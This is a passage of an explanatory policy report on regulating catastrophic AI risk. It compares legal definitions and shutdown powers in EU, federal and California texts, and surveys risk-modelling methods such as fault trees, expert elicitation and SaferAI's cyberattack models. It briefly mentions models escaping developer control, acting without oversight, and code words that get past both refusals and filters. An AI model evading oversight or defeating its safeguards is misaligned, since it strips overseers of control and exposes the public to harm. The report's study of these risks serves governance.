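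The presumption at 10^25 operations partly fixes this, because a model does not drop below the threshold when a rival overtakes it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. But the threshold measures the computation used in training, and a provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite exceeding it. The presumption is best understood as a rule about who must look for risks, and it doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular harm counts.

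The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses might cover a slow loss of skill instead. Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. This duty comes close to addressing the hospital's problem, but a doctor who is aware of the bias can still forget how to read a scan unaided. Even this duty may not apply to the ministry's software, because the Act exempts software that only does a preparatory task for an official's assessment, if it poses no significant risk of harm. Yet the ministry's staff would lose their skill by leaving that preparation to software for years.

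### Powers to stop a model

A law can require a developer to study a harm without allowing anyone to stop the model that might cause it, as California's S.B. 53 does. Large developers must publish a safety framework and send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The Attorney General can enforce civil penalties for non-compliance, but no state official can order a shutdown. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes the approach as "very light-touch" and much narrower than S.B. 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed.

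Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and it can fine a provider that does not comply. The article doesn't require the harm to be imminent.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model, including one that a developer uses only internally, if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would take effect on delivery and last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding based on the facts at that time.

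The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this requires the risk to be present or impending, but not the harm. A model on sale today that could help a poisoner presents a risk today, even if no epidemic follows for ten years. On that reading, "imminent" excludes almost nothing, and the Secretary could act against any model that meets the basic definition of catastrophic risk. But courts usually try to give every word some effect, and the rest of the bill suggests a narrower meaning. The Secretary may skip the usual notice to the developer only when the risk is so imminent that there is no time for it, and the section concerns emergencies.

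The narrower meaning of "imminent" suits rare catastrophes badly. If the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic is a steady 1% a year, it is about 0.08% in any month, and officials would see no increase from one month to the next. The epidemic becomes imminent in the everyday sense when somebody starts preparing an attack, and by then the attacker may already have what they need from the model. Drafters could avoid this problem by asking whether harm might occur before the ordinary procedure could prevent it. A model already on sale with failed safeguards would meet that test even if nobody had uncovered a plot.

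For risks short of an emergency, the FRONTIER Act relies on licensed outside bodies that assess the largest developers at least every six months. If one of them finds that a model's risk outweighs its benefits but is not imminent, it must recommend corrective action, and the developer must describe in writing what it has done or intends to do. The bill sets penalties for failing to send that description but leaves it to later regulations to specify when corrective action is mandatory, so such a finding might not change a decision.

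In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic was showing members of Congress a draft AI bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm on the scale that S.B. 53 requires. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. This list omits chemical and nuclear weapons, as well as murder and theft by an unsupervised model. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for the order. Other accounts, including CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, use "imminent" instead of "near-term". The difference could matter for a model that might cause harm within a year or so, but the draft is private, so its wording can't be checked.

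Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reports. He seems right about the stop power, since the draft lists fewer causes and requires a judge to agree before anything stops. Anthropic's June framework included a stronger option that let an agency act provisionally against an imminent catastrophic risk, with a court deciding afterwards. Neither text is law, and as of mid-October Congress had yet to pass any federal AI law. In early November Baker Botts still counted Anthropic's draft among several competing proposals. Another is a Senate bill on catastrophic risk, which The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* attributes to John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz.

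California officials may gain the power to halt AI models sooner. On 18 November 2026, Newsom released recommendations that would let officials halt a model if they had "compelling evidence" that a catastrophe was imminent or people were in serious danger of losing control of the model, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. An order to halt a model would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. They would step in when a company refused to contain its system, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

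The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Such a cap targets an activity directly, so officials might be able to use it before a harm is imminent. The recommendations are not binding unless the legislature acts on them. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on shutdown authority and incident reporting.

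### Four harms, text by text

The table assumes that every model involved is above the relevant compute threshold. The epidemic kills thousands, and the cyberattack destroys $3 billion of property in one incident. The 1,000 incidents are thefts of $5 million each, committed through the same model with no common plan. The slow loss is the one in the hospital and the ministry. The row for the states follows California's wording, so a lawyer in New York or Illinois should compare the local text, especially for the cyberattack, where the result depends on one phrase.

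| Text | AI-assisted epidemic | Large cyberattack | 1,000 incidents of $5 million | Slow loss of skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, systemic-risk duties and recall power | Yes | Yes | Probably, if the thefts depend on the most advanced capabilities | Doubtful |
| S.B. 53, RAISE Act, S.B. 315: duties only | Yes, unless the help was already public | Only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight or evades control | No | No |
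| FRONTIER Act, duties to assess | Yes, unless the help was already public | Yes, if the model acts alone or gives help that is not public | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency order | Only if the risk is "present or impending" | Only if the risk is "present or impending" | No | No |
| Anthropic's draft, court order | Only if near-term | Only if near-term | Probably not | No |
| California's proposed shutdown | Only if imminent | Only if imminent, or if people may lose control of the model | Not on the amount alone | No |

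"Probably not" in the row for Anthropic's draft is an inference. News reports do not mention a single-incident condition, but Anthropic's framework recommends a definition in line with S.B. 53, which has one.

### Why drafters chose narrow terms

Legal certainty is one reason for defining harm by a number of deaths. Under the FRONTIER Act, anyone who wilfully violates an emergency order could go to prison for up to ten years and face civil penalties of up to $10 million for each day of violation. People who face such penalties need to know in advance what the law forbids, and a number of deaths is clearer than a phrase such as "serious harm to society".

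Limiting a definition to the worst outcomes also lets legislators impose demanding duties on a few very large companies without burdening everyone else.

Drafters also worry about how officials might use a broad power. In June 2026, American export-control restrictions led Anthropic to halt access to two of its models for nearly three weeks. Anthropic's framework from the same month proposes that an agency should act only on listed violations, never on its own view of the risk, and should treat all developers alike. A president who disliked a company could misuse a vague power to stop dangerous models. Anthropic also has an interest in limiting powers that officials could use against it, so legislators should judge the argument on its merits. The FRONTIER Act addresses the same concern by making emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a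 model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The clause would not stop an official who sincerely relied on another ground, such as export control.

Wider wording could also cover minor harms. Suppose legislators deleted "single incident" and counted total damage. A model with 200 million users would pass $1 billion if its mistakes cost each user just over $5 a year. Every popular product would count as a catastrophic risk, so the term would no longer distinguish catastrophic risks from ordinary ones. A better amendment would combine the damage from incidents within twelve months that share a cause in the model, such as one flaw or one method of defeating its safeguards. Officials would have to trace each theft to that cause, which is slow, but the 1,000 thefts could count without including every small mistake.

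California has already tried somewhat wider terms in S.B. 1047. The bill counted $500 million in damage from a "series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure, and a general clause covered other grave harms of comparable severity. Newsom vetoed the bill more because of which models it covered than because of these phrases, so the veto is poor evidence that wider wording cannot pass.

The California Legislative Analyst's Office's *All Initiatives* describes a proposed ballot measure that went further by listing workforce displacement among the harms that companies must plan for. A state commission would certify the companies each year and could delay some expansions of AI capability. A list that includes job losses comes closer to covering accumulative harm than anything in the table. But it would also give the commission enormous discretion, because nearly every useful AI system displaces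 some work.

The November recommendations cover only catastrophic risk, not discrimination, job loss or harm to children's mental health. CalMatters reports that their co-authors argue that having qualified auditors for catastrophic risk will make it easier to evaluate other harms later. That is plausible for harms an auditor can find by testing a model, but it helps much less in the hospital case, where someone has to test the doctors.

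There are strong reasons to define harm narrowly for shutdown orders and prison terms, but much weaker ones for a duty to write an assessment. Yet the American texts use the same core definition for both. S.B. 53 does not authorize shutdown orders, so California accepted the gaps of a narrow definition even though the duties attached to it are light. A drafter could keep the requirements of a single incident, a listed cause and some form of imminence for shutdown orders, and use a wider definition for assessments that adds up harm over time and has no closed list of causes.

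Federal pre-emption, the power of Congress to override state law, could make some gaps permanent. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new duties on developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing of that risk, or incident reporting. The bar on incident reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" of any size. A $5 million theft would normally be too small for the federal reporting duty, and a state could not require the developer to report it either. States could still regulate organisations that use AI, so California could require its hospitals to test their doctors with the software switched off.

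## Identifying possible harms and mapping how they would happen

Analysts have to describe how a harm would happen before they can estimate how likely it is. This description, called a scenario, traces the steps from a hazard to the harm. Analysts turn it into a risk model by giving each step a probability or a quantity. Reviewers can challenge those numbers, but if nobody wrote a scenario down, they have no number to challenge and the total risk estimate leaves it out.

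### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree traces a harm back to its causes. The analyst writes the harm at the top, asks what would cause it, and then asks the same about each cause. The analyst joins causes with AND if all of them must occur, or with OR if any one is enough.

A small tree for the epidemic case might have this event at the top: an attacker gets working instructions for a pathogen from a frontier model. That happens if the model has the knowledge AND either of these occurs:

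- the attacker runs a stolen copy of the model with its safeguards removed, OR
- the model fails to refuse the request AND the filter that checks its answers misses this one.

Analysts look for the smallest combinations of causes that would produce the top event. There are two such combinations here, and they show that a better filter does not reduce the risk from a stolen copy.

An event tree starts with a first failure, such as the model failing to refuse, and works forward. If the filter catches the answer, the attempt ends there. If it doesn't, the developer's staff may notice what the user is doing and close the account. If they don't, the user may or may not manage the laboratory work. The tree has four endings: a blocked answer, a closed account, a failed experiment and a pathogen. Even after the account is closed, a user who already has half the instructions can take them to another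 company's model, and the fault tree above has no branch for that.

An event tree is of little use for a slow loss of skill, because there is no first failure to start from. An analyst can still work back from the result, which here is that the ministry can no longer judge its software's assessments. This happens if the officials who could judge them have left and nobody has trained their successors to work without the software.

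### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) describes it as the first large-scale use of both event trees and fault trees. The team, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, had much the same problem as a regulator of frontier models, because no commercial reactor of the kinds it studied had ever melted down. But pumps, valves and generators fail often enough to leave records. The team used event trees to lay out what could follow a broken pipe or a power cut, and fault trees to work out how each safety system could fail. Combining them gave an estimate of about one core melt for every 20,000 years that a reactor runs. The executive summary compared the danger to the public with that of falling meteorites.

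The Commission later asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group reported in 1978 that the trees were a sound method but that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. The reviewers could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. They questioned the study's completeness and its treatment of common causes, which are single events that disable several safeguards at once. They also accepted that no tree can be strictly complete, so analysts have to show that whatever they left out adds little to the risk. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary.

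Two months later, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water, and cut back the emergency cooling. Part of the core melted. The study had already found that small leaks and human error mattered more than the large pipe breaks that had worried designers. But its trees dealt mainly with operators who failed to do something necessary, and covered little about operators who did the wrong thing for an understandable reason.

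Other accidents showed how much common causes matter. In March 1975, a few months before the final report, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire burned more than 1,600 cables and disabled emergency cooling systems that should have backed each other up. In 2011, a tsunami flooded backup generators and electrical equipment at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three reactors melted down.

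Assessors can easily make the same mistake with AI safeguards. If a model fails to refuse one harmful request in 100, and the filter misses one harmful answer in 100, multiplying the two gives one success in 10,000 attempts. But if one attempt in 1,000 uses code words that get past both safeguards, attackers succeed about 1.1 times in 1,000, which is eleven times as often. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current AI risk models assume that their parameters are independent. They think this is rarely justified, since a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Checking the assumption soon becomes laborious, because five parameters form ten pairs and ten parameters form 45.

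Reactor analysts also had an advantage over AI assessors because they could use the plant's drawings to list every pump and valve. A language model has no comparable list of parts, and its users keep finding new uses for it.

### Searching by the features of the AI system

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, offer a substitute for the missing drawings. Their assessors work through four categories:

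- **Capabilities:** what the system can do, such as planning.
- **Domain knowledge:** what it knows that could enable harm, such as biology or cybersecurity.
- **Affordances:** what its setting allows it to do, such as using the internet.
- **Impact domains:** who or what could suffer, such as people's health or public institutions.

For each item, assessors ask what new harm would become possible if it reached the highest plausible level for that system and everything else stayed the same. For a model with ordinary planning ability and an expert's knowledge of viruses, they would identify the epidemic. They can then look at combinations of items, since knowledge of cybersecurity may be fairly harmless until the system also has access to a company's network. They also consider separately the harm a system could cause by doing something badly and by doing something well. Standard tests measure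 mistakes more easily than harmful skill, so without this step the list would probably overrepresent mistakes.

The assessors then connect features to harms by working both forwards, as in event trees, and backwards, as in fault trees. At each step they can consult a list of ways harm spreads or grows. In one of the paper's examples, medical software makes skewed diagnoses. Small harms add up, other hospitals adopt similar models with the same fault, and doctors adapt their practices until they rely on the software. This example comes close to the hospital's loss of skill, so the list gives assessors at least a prompt to write down an accumulative harm.

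Wisakanto and colleagues say that nobody could list every way AI might cause harm. They choose breadth over depth, and would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one. This seems the right preference for a regulator, who can ask for more depth later, but only on paths to harm that someone has mentioned. When they described their tool, it was still an early spreadsheet in its first user tests, so any advantage over less structured searches was unproven.

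### Cutting 560 combinations to a few

A broad search can produce more scenarios than anyone has time to model. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) write that Wisakanto's approach leaves a systematic but potentially overwhelming choice of scenarios. Their method defines a scenario by its actor, target and vector (the type of attack). For cyberattacks, the actors fall into five levels, from hobbyists to the most capable states, and the targets are sectors such as banking and healthcare. Combining these with a list of attack types gives 560 combinations.

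The team first narrows the list to attacks that have been common, with a few novel elements for variety, and drops unrealistic combinations such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded defence target. It then looks for scenarios in which AI would make a large difference by adding skill, allowing many more attacks, or making something possible for the first time. Cyber experts check the choices. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports nine cybersecurity risk models built with this method.

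Nine models are manageable, but the order in which the team eliminates combinations of attacker and target matters. Without AI, a hobbyist is no threat to a defence target because hobbyists lack skill, but a frontier model might supply it. If the team drops that combination as implausible in the first round, it won't consider it in the second, where it might have ranked high. It would be safer to ask what AI changes before asking what is plausible. The five levels of attacker also leave out AI systems that act without a human attacker, so anyone using the method to study loss of control would need a different list of actors.

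After choosing a scenario, Murray and colleagues break it down much as a fault tree does, into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the steps that must succeed and the damage. They split each step until an expert could estimate it. Splitting makes the estimates easier to check, but it can leave out some of the ways an attack could succeed. An expert who estimates whether a state's hackers could get into a network will draw on everything they know about break-ins. If the analyst instead asks three questions about stolen passwords, the expert's answers no longer cover a bribed employee. It can therefore be better to leave a step whole when there are good records of how often it succeeds but poor records of how it succeeds.

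Murray and colleagues do not claim that the method works for accumulative harm, where diffuse risks build up through cascading effects over time. Their example is disruption of the labour market. A regulator who relied on the method alone would miss the harms in the hospital and ministry cases.

### Writing down events that nobody has imagined

Scenario selection is limited to scenarios already on the list. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a routine for adding to that list. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. The routine is meant to keep moving events out of the third group and to counter what the paper calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience.

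Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed catastrophe stories and that insurance underwriters then estimate how likely each event is and what it would cost. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the cycle would start again. The writers would work independently of the underwriters, which makes sense because writers who had to price their own stories would be tempted to write only the ones they could price. Carpenter and colleagues also expect the process to calm some fears, since an underwriter may give a vivid but implausible story a very low probability.

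Their precedent comes from American terrorism insurance. In a 2024 request for data, the government asked insurers to imagine a car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium. It specified the wind speed and direction, and asked for likely losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. With that much detail, an insurer can look up which buildings and employees it covers in the area.

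This precedent supports only half of the proposal, because the government asked what the bomb would cost and not how likely it was. Detail helps in estimating cost but misleads about likelihood, because each added detail makes a story less probable, yet readers tend to find detailed stories more believable. The chance of that exact bomb on that exact corner is practically zero, and a regulator would want to know the chance of any radioactive bomb in any American city. Underwriters should therefore price the whole class of events that a story represents. Even then, the process only reduces the number of harms nobody has imagined, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that it cannot eliminate them.

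### The paths missing from the list

A total risk estimate adds up the probabilities of the scenarios a developer has identified, so leaving out a path has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. Suppose a developer models nine separate paths to a catastrophe, each with a yearly probability of 0.1%, and the regulator's limit is 1%. The total of 0.9% is within the limit, but a tenth path with a probability of 0.2% would have put it over. A developer that searches less carefully will also report less risk, so a legal limit on the total creates a bad incentive.

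Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, conclude that many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds on risk. A lower bound is useful for finding the weakest step or comparing two safeguards. But it can't show a regulator that a model is safe enough, because that requires knowing how high the risk might be.

Structured search can find gaps between known risks, but it is less good at finding risks outside its own categories. Ziosi and colleagues cite earlier researchers' warning that lists of risk types can seem complete when they are not, and an assessor who has filled in every row may well stop looking.

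A second team can help estimate how many scenarios the first one missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals on two occasions and counting how many are caught both times. If one team finds 20 scenarios, another finds 15, and ten are on both lists, the same method gives an estimate of 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30 scenarios in all. The teams have found 25 different ones, so about five are missing. The estimate is rough because the formula assumes that the teams search independently and that every scenario is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams have probably read the same papers, so their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. Adding more teams won't fix this if they all share the same blind spot.

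In open-ended testing, people work without a fixed script to make a system cause harm, so they may discover a path to harm that nobody had listed. Jackson and colleagues welcome a move towards more realistic tests, such as the simulated networks that Britain's AI Security Institute uses for cyberattacks. But testers may fail to produce a harm that someone else could, and Wisakanto and colleagues expect that testers will usually not bring out everything a system can do. A test that lasts a few weeks also won't reveal a loss of skill that takes ten years to develop.

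A regulator can also hold back part of the permitted risk as a reserve for unknown paths to harm. The EU's Code of Practice requires something similar. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers must include a safety margin to cover later improvements in the model, tests that missed what it could do, and safeguards that people get around. Nobody can calculate the right size of the reserve from the list of known paths, so it is a policy choice, like the factor of one hundred that American regulators used for animal studies. A fixed amount is better than a percentage of the estimated risk, which would give the smallest reserve to the developer that had found the fewest paths.

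A safeguard can sometimes stop a path to harm that nobody has thought of, if it blocks a step that many paths share. An attacker who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence needs the DNA, so a company that screens DNA orders may stop the attack whichever AI model gave the advice. Screening would not stop an attacker who starts from a natural sample, and most slow harms have no obvious shared step.

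### What the 2026 reviews found unresolved

Neither of two 2026 reviews of open problems found an accepted way to decide when a list of scenarios is long enough. Jackson and colleagues report that no objective test exists. Even in cybersecurity, which has well-established catalogues of attack methods, coverage is partial. They know of no equivalent catalogue for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, for harmful manipulation or for loss of control. Experts also disagree about which kind of tree or network suits which risk, so two teams that model the same scenario may produce results that are hard to compare.

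Most current models also describe a single moment. They pair a likely attack with a fixed defence, although attackers and defenders both adapt, sometimes within hours. Analysts could model those reactions, but each one they add requires more numbers that nobody has measured. Many of the workshop's experts doubted that the extra complexity was worthwhile with such poor data.

Ziosi and colleagues leave open how to identify events with no precedent. Databases of AI incidents are of limited help because many of them depend on voluntary reports and may favour incidents that attracted public attention over the most likely or most severe ones. They also find that many developers' safety frameworks focus more on what a model can do than on the tools, access and settings that people give it. Developers also assess their models early, but much of the harm may appear only after other companies have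 built products on them.

### What a regulator should ask to see

The EU's Code of Practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define it, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what the state of the art is. A regulator who asks only for the developer's risk model will therefore see only the scenarios the developer chose to include. A full register of scenarios, including those the developer considered and dropped, would be more useful.

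For each scenario it kept, the developer should record the steps from hazard to harm, the assumptions behind them, the quality of the evidence and how much the result depends on each assumption. Wisakanto and colleagues require roughly this of their assessors. Ziosi and colleagues would add how the developer searched, what it treated as out of scope and what it has changed since the last version. A regulator could then see, for example, whether the developer removed a path to harm from the record shortly before a release.

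The reasons for dropping a scenario need particular care, because some of them say nothing about how dangerous it is.

| Developer's reason for dropping a scenario | Question for the regulator to ask |
|---|---|
| It has never happened | What evidence, apart from the lack of cases, suggests that it is unlikely? |
| Attackers lack the skill | Could this model, or the next one, supply the skill? |
| Another scenario covers it | Would the same safeguards stop both? |
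| Nobody can estimate it | Who will judge it in words, and which decision will depend on that judgement? |
| It falls outside the legal definition | Does any other law or office cover it? |

Someone other than the developer should check the register. Some of the experts that Jackson and colleagues consulted wanted developers to build the basic risk models and outside evaluators to challenge and extend them. An organisation that sells advice to a developer should not later audit the same work. Detailed scenarios could help an attacker, so the public might see a summary while the regulator and a few trusted specialists see the full register.

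The regulator can also test the reviewers. Murray and colleagues gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, including three they had falsified, and he objected to all three. That shows he could spot a wrong number, which is easier than noticing a missing path to harm. To test for the harder skill, a regulator could remove a known scenario from a register, send the register to the reviewers and see whether they notice the omission.

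## Estimating the probability of events that have not happened

Analysts can take some of the numbers that a risk model needs from records. For the rest, they rely on expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists, whose answers may differ a hundredfold. The final figure depends a good deal on how analysts ask the questions and combine the answers.

### Baseline and uplift

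Analysts usually estimate the baseline risk without AI first and then the uplift from AI. At SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that develops methods for managing AI risk, Murray and colleagues multiply the four factors of a cyberattack to get the expected damage per year. This example uses invented figures:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | +20% |
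| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 25 | +25% |
| Probability that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% | +50% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | +10% |
| Expected damage per year | $8 million | $19.8 million | +148% |

The expected damage more than doubles even though no factor rises by more than half. Testing only whether AI makes attacks succeed more often would miss most of the increase.

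Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine types of cyberattack. They took most of their baselines from police, government and security-company figures for the previous two or three years, before attackers used AI widely. These records are incomplete, because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often hide breaches. If a type of attack has never happened, the baseline number of attempts is zero, and any percentage increase on zero is still zero. The analyst then has to estimate the new number of attempts directly, which is harder than estimating a change.

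To estimate uplift, the team had to connect a model's abilities to each factor. It used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 flaws that people found in real software. Experts answered questions such as how likely a criminal group would be to complete a given step of the attack if it had full use of a model that could solve tasks only up to a certain difficulty. Their answers for about five tasks of increasing difficulty give a rough curve of that likelihood. When a developer releases a new model, a regulator can look up its benchmark score on the curve without assembling the experts again.

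The estimates are weakest where they link benchmark results to attacks. Neither benchmark measures how well a model can trick an employee into giving up a password, although some of the nine attacks begin that way. The estimates also assume that attackers can get past the model's safeguards and that defenders don't improve their methods in response. A regulator should therefore read them as estimates of the uplift before safeguards or better defenses reduce it.

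### How the IDEA procedure works

SaferAI's experts followed the IDEA procedure (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). It is a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, learn what the others think and answer again.

1. Each expert studies the evidence and makes a first set of estimates alone.
2. The group meets to discuss the estimates and the reasons for them.
3. Each expert revises the estimates in private.
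4. The organisers combine the revised estimates.

Before the meeting, each expert gives the lowest plausible value for each quantity, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and a percentage for how sure they are that the true value lies between the two limits. Because everyone has already committed to an estimate, a confident speaker has less influence on where the others start. People asked for a 90% range tend to make it too narrow, and letting experts choose their own confidence level is meant to reduce that error.

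The work is slow. For a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI ability, or 50 sets of numbers. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts and nine accepted. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, ran the discussion and questioned the experts' reasoning.

Some experts still gave odd answers. One gave a value with AI that was only a third of the baseline, and seems to have overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for the easiest and hardest tasks. The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guess was far from the group's average, as people who know they are in a minority arguably should. The correlation ranged from 0.08 (almost none) for one expert to 0.8 for another. This check tests only consistency, since the whole group could be wrong.

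### Monte Carlo simulation

A Monte Carlo simulation keeps the range of plausible values for each factor, which is lost when an analyst multiplies only the best guesses. A computer picks a value for each factor at random, choosing the more plausible values more often, then multiplies the values and records the result. After many thousands of runs, the spread of results shows how uncertain the total is, and the analyst can estimate the chance that it exceeds any given amount.

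The computer needs a curve for each range. For quantities without a natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers, SaferAI uses the PERT distribution. If *a* is the lowest possible value, *b* the highest and *m* the most likely, its mean is

μ = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6.

Suppose an expert thinks there are most likely 20 groups of attackers, but there could be as few as 10 or as many as 120. The mean is (10 + 4 × 20 + 120) / 6 = 35, which is 1.75 times the best guess. If three factors in the model had ranges of this shape, multiplying the best guesses would give an answer more than five times too low.

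The simulation also has to account for the fact that one expert's answers tend to be correlated. If one expert gives each of three steps a 10% chance of success and another gives each step 50%, their answers imply total probabilities of 0.1% and 12.5%, which average 6.3%. Drawing each step's value from either expert at random would lower the average to 2.7%, and many runs would combine the answers into a view that neither expert holds. Murray and colleagues avoid this by drawing all the values in a run from the same expert.

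Their simulation covers the experts' uncertainty about average yearly damage, not how bad the worst year might be. The researchers expect the method to understate the risk where a few disasters cause most of the harm, and they recommend modelling the extreme cases separately. This seriously limits the method's use for rare catastrophes.

### Steps that succeed or fail together

Suppose an attack has five steps and an expert gives each one a 30% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If they all succeed or fail together, for example because each depends on whether the attacker is competent, the chance is 30%. The same five estimates can therefore give overall probabilities that differ by a factor of more than 120.

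Most real attacks fall in between. An attacker who has managed the hardest part of a plan is probably more skilled and patient than average, and so has a better chance at the next part. Assessors can account for this, as with Tokson's chain of steps, by asking experts for the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have succeeded. If the first step has a 30% chance and each of the four later steps has an 80% chance, the total is about 12%. This works only if the experts understand the question, because an expert who thinks of an average attacker at every step will give answers that are too low.

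SaferAI's experts estimated the probability of each step assuming the previous one had succeeded. But its models treat the number of attackers and their chance of success as unrelated, although an easier attack would probably attract more people. This omission could matter more for attacks meant to cause an epidemic, since hardly anyone attempts one now, perhaps partly because it is so hard.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

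In December 2025 SaferAI published its results for the nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For seven of the nine, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI of that autumn than without AI. Phishing had the largest relative increase.

The nine human experts, however, worked on only one of these scenarios, the ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, play five fictional cybersecurity experts, and a human expert checked the numbers for implausible values. The finding about seven scenarios is therefore based mostly on the model's estimates of how useful such models are to criminals.

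The team compared the simulated experts with the human ones on the ransomware scenario. Their probability estimates differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Combining the factors widened the gap, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The simulated experts may therefore have understated the risk in the other eight scenarios. But the humans may instead have overstated the risk in the ransomware scenario, and nobody has a record of the true uplift to check either group against.

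The humans disagreed widely about quantities, and more so as the benchmark tasks got harder. They disagreed less about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while an estimate of the number of attackers has no upper limit.

In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts reasoned that current tools might mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. The estimates also fell because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same. In the example with 20 groups of attackers, cutting the highest value from 120 to 30 reduces the mean from 35 to 20, even though no one has judged that there will be fewer attackers.

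Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now, and suggest using the models to compare risks and set priorities. Even these comparisons need care, because the shape of a range can make risk appear to fall.

### Two estimates for an AI-assisted epidemic

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), written for the non-profit research organisation GovAI, estimates how much AI might raise the risk of an epidemic that one person or a very small group causes deliberately. The model multiplies six factors: how many people have the education and money to try, what share could make a virus in a laboratory, what share would avoid being stopped, what share would want to do it, how likely a release is to become an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people, and how many people such an epidemic would kill. The evidence is fairly good for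 how many people have the education and money and for deaths in natural pandemics, but poor for how many people would want to cause an epidemic.

In Righetti's main scenario, AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza, and it helps them plan an attack well enough to satisfy a panel of security experts. He estimates that, with no new safeguards, the yearly probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. That adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year, which he values at about $100 billion.

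The summary accompanying the report, GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives a rise in probability from 0.1% to 0.6%, equivalent to about 10,000 expected deaths or $120 billion a year. These probabilities match the median estimates of the eleven outside reviewers in the full report, not Righetti's own. The difference between the two sets of estimates is small compared with the uncertainty in either. Righetti's 90% range is 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI advance and 0.15% to 13% with it.

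In his model, the number of people able to make a virus rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the probability of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold because most of the newly capable people belong to groups he considers less likely to attempt it. He also assumes that people with less training become twice as willing to try when success looks more likely. If their willingness stayed the same, his central figures imply that the risk would rise between four and five times instead of seven or eight. Much of the increase therefore depends on a guess about motives, which no test of an AI model can check.

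Righetti's baseline of 2,000 expected deaths a year is the median of 100,000 simulation runs, and 90% of the results lie between 146 and 35,000. A regulator comparing expected harm with the cost of a safeguard needs the mean, which is well above the median when the range is this lopsided. If the results follow a lognormal curve, a common shape for quantities that come from multiplying several others, the mean would be about 8,000.

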